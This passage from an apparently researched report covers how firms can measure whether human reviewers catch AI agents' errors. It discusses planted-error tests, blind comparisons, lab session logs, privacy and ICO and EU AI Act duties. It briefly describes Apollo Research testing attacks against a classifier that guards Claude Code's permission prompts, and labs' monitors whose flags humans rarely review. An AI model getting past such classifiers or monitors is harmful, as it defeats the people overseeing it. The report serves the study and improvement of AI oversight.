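3. Spread the errors out. In the example, 200 in one week would be nearly 5% of all requests, while 20 a week for ten weeks would be about 0.5%.
4. Tell the reviewer straight after the decision, before they phone a supplier about a payment that doesn't exist.
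5. Remove the planted requests from business records and from any data that might train the agent.

Reviewers also need an instruction to treat every alarming request as real, or they may dismiss a real one as a test.

A firm could get a high or low catch rate from the same reviewers depending on which errors it chooses for the test. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 75% of the hidden defects in one programming task and 8% in another. The firm should therefore decide on the mix of easy and hard errors before the test and publish it with the result.

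Reusing the same errors also makes the test easier. When Apollo Research tested the classifier that replaces permission prompts in Claude Code, it shared some successful attacks with Anthropic and withheld others. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on attacks the company had never seen, and the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed. If Apollo had reused the shared attacks, nobody could have told whether the classifier had improved generally or only on those examples. A deployer could similarly have someone outside the reviewing team write the errors and save some for the following year.

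Even a well-designed test probably overstates how many errors people catch in ordinary work, as Pistillo and colleagues note, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. The test is still more relevant to the firm than most published research because it uses the firm's own staff and its own kind of request. Dhanorkar and colleagues observe that most studies of AI oversight are either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks.

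The test should also be fair to reviewers. The firm can tell them in advance that it plants errors, and why, without saying when. A careful reviewer should be able to detect each planted error from the information on the screen. The firm should not discipline anyone for a low score, because reviewers who fear punishment may start rejecting everything doubtful or warn each other about planted requests.

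A low score may also be the employer's fault. In the example, opening 1,500 requests for three minutes each takes 75 hours, a full week's work for two people. Opening all 4,000 would take 200 hours, a week's work for more than five people. If the firm employs only two reviewers, they can't check every request at that pace.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Planted errors work best when everyone can agree on what counts as an error. For matters of judgement, such as whether to settle an insurance claim, a blind comparison is often more practical. Reviewers get the facts of a case, record their own decision, and only then see what the AI recommended.

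Suppose an insurer's reviewers normally change 2% of the AI's recommendations. When they decide 200 claims without seeing its recommendations, their decisions differ from the AI's in 24, or 12%. The gap suggests that seeing a recommendation makes reviewers more likely to accept it. But some of the 24 differences may be the reviewers' mistakes, so a senior colleague examines those claims without knowing which decision came from the AI, and sides with the reviewer in 14.

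The AI was therefore wrong in at least 14 of the 200 claims, or 7%. If that rate holds for all claims, reviewers who change 2% of recommendations correct at most about 29% of the AI's errors. The true figure could be lower, because some of their changes may be mistakes, and the AI and the blind reviewer may have made the same mistake in some claims. The estimate is also rough because it is based on only 14 errors.

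Some claims may have no single right answer. The insurer can check this by giving the same claims to two reviewers separately. If the reviewers disagree with each other nearly as often as they disagree with the AI, most of the disagreement is ordinary variation between people.

A blind comparison takes more work per case than normal review, because each reviewer has to do the whole job without help. It also doesn't suit work that people no longer do by hand. A programmer can't easily decide in advance which of a hundred commands an agent should run next, but could write down what a correct result would look like before opening the agent's code.

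### What labs can add

Deployers can do most of this measurement themselves, but labs and vendors hold some of the records they need. A single job may send hundreds of requests to a lab's model. If the deployer attached the same session number to each request, the lab could link them and return one record per session, with the model version, start and end times, tools called and number of times the model stopped to ask a question. The deployer would add what only it can see, such as whether anybody opened the result.

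Labs could also report the longest runs alongside the median, because the median can stay the same when the longest runs change. A lab with millions of sessions can publish the 99.9th percentile. Only one session in a thousand is longer than that, so a deployer with 500 sessions a week can't learn much from it and would do better to have somebody read its ten longest runs each week.

Notice of model updates from the lab would help a deployer decide when to repeat its tests. A useful notice would state whether the new version asks for clarification less often, takes more actions per request or changes a default permission. The lab could measure the first two by running the old and new versions on the same tasks. Customers use models in too many ways for a lab to predict every change, so a deployer should still repeat a small test after each update.

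Labs have also published little about their own reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's figures that its monitors flag about 100,000 internal transcripts a week, of which people review about 50. Those 50 are at most 0.0001% of all transcripts on the company's most-used internal platform. The oversight may still be adequate if automatic filters pick out the right 50. But Anthropic wrote that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the human review, and Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of reviewers at any lab. They have some interest in recommending such tests, because Apollo carries out similar ones on labs' automatic monitors.

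The time people take to clear flags could also give early warning that they are overloaded. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could review only 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years. A company would presumably work faster in an emergency, perhaps by letting other AI systems resolve the flags. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report flags resolved by AI separately.

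### Privacy limits

Some of these records contain private information about customers. In its study of API customers, Anthropic left out any group of similar actions that came from too few customers. This protects people who might be identified by a rare activity, but it can also hide unusual and highly autonomous uses, which an auditor would particularly want to know about.

A deployer has fuller access to its own records, but storing everything creates a risk of leaks. As a compromise, it could keep basic facts about every action, such as the time, the tool and whether a person opened the request, and the full content only for a random sample. A sample of 300 a week would be enough for the checks described above but not for investigating a particular accident, so the deployer might also keep the content of actions that are hard to reverse.

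Review times and catch rates are also information about employees. Reporting them by team protects individuals in a large department, but in a team of two, each reviewer can work out the other's score from the average. A small firm could combine several months of results, or have an outside tester keep the individual scores.

### What law and guidance ask for

The ICO recommends several of these measures in *Human review*, part of its AI audit toolkit. It advises organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reason, and to give reviewers a manageable caseload. It also advises organisations to document how they test the AI, including the sampling method, sample size and tolerated error rate, and to report the results to senior management.

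The number of actions a firm needs to check depends on the error rate it will tolerate. A firm that will tolerate an error rate of 0.1% can't show that it meets this standard by checking 300 actions. Even if it found no errors, the rule of three would put the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate at about 1%.

The toolkit treats testing the reviewers themselves as optional. Its "options to consider" include mystery shopping exercises, which use deliberately misleading information to check that human input is meaningful. A firm could therefore follow all the main recommendations on that page and still not know what share of errors its reviewers catch. According to Data Protection Report (2019), a legal blog, the ICO already wanted regular risk reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with an AI system and could not show they had really assessed its output.

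The regulator's wider guidance, the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), is still a draft, dated 31 March, and will inform a statutory code of practice. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that under the draft, human involvement must be active and more than a "token gesture". A record that nobody opened a request would be strong evidence against active involvement. A catch rate of 25% is harder to interpret, because a reviewer can seriously consider a decision and still get it wrong.

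The EU's AI Act will require many deployers to keep some of the underlying records. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system, and to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Other articles require the companies that build these systems to include automatic event logging and ways for people to oversee and stop the system.

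These duties don't apply yet. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, its new timetable covers the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, which include the logging and oversight duties.

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
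|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products as safety components | 2 August 2028 |

Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* explains that the delay is meant to allow time to prepare technical standards and other support. Many agents will probably remain outside these rules after the delay, because writing code or paying refunds is not usually a high-risk use under the Act.

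Article 26 doesn't require deployers to measure their catch rate or meet a minimum one. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short to measure discovery time. If a yearly audit finds a wrong decision ten months after the AI made it, a deployer that kept only six months of logs may be unable to tell whether anyone reviewed it.

International guidance that followed a meeting of AI safety experts in Singapore in May 2026 deals with agents more directly. It recommends keeping logs that let people reconstruct an agent's actions, and monitoring that doesn't rely on the agent's own reports. It also recommends loosening approval requirements only as an agent proves reliable, and choosing where humans make decisions based on how risky and reversible an action is. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't set a catch rate either, but it prioritises research into how people's oversight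 changes after deployment.

### The objection to approving everything

Anthropic argues that requiring approval of every action, which a regulator might see as the simplest remedy, would add friction without necessarily adding safety. This argument suits the company, because its customers find its agents more useful with fewer interruptions, but the worked example gives the argument some independent support.

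If the firm's agent had to ask before all 10,000 actions, spending three minutes on each request would take 500 hours a week, or more than 13 full-time reviewers. The firm's existing two reviewers could still open only 1,500 requests, or 15% of the total. If errors were spread evenly and reviewers still caught two-thirds of those they looked at, they would stop 10% of all errors. This is no better than before, although the reported review rate would have risen from 40% to 100%. The result could even be worse, since people pay less attention as prompts accumulate.

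The objection is weaker if errors cluster in unprompted actions. If 95 of 100 errors occur there, the original arrangement stops about one, while opening 1,500 requests chosen at random from all 10,000 would stop about ten. A firm needs to know where its errors occur before it can tell whether more prompts would help.

Watching an agent and stepping in also has limits. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise this way, because people can test and compare the results before releasing them. In other fields, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that people have to assess an agent's actions while it works, because reviewing finished outputs can't reliably catch its errors and testing every possible sequence of actions beforehand is impossible. For an action that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy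 of a record, approval beforehand may be the last chance to prevent harm.

The firm could instead choose more carefully which 1,500 actions its reviewers open. If it could identify 1,500 that contained half of all the errors, and reviewers caught two-thirds of those, they would stop a third of all errors in the same 75 hours.

How well this works depends on the AI system as well as the reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. Over 10,000 cases, the second system would need 960 fewer reviews. A buyer who compared only accuracy would miss this difference.
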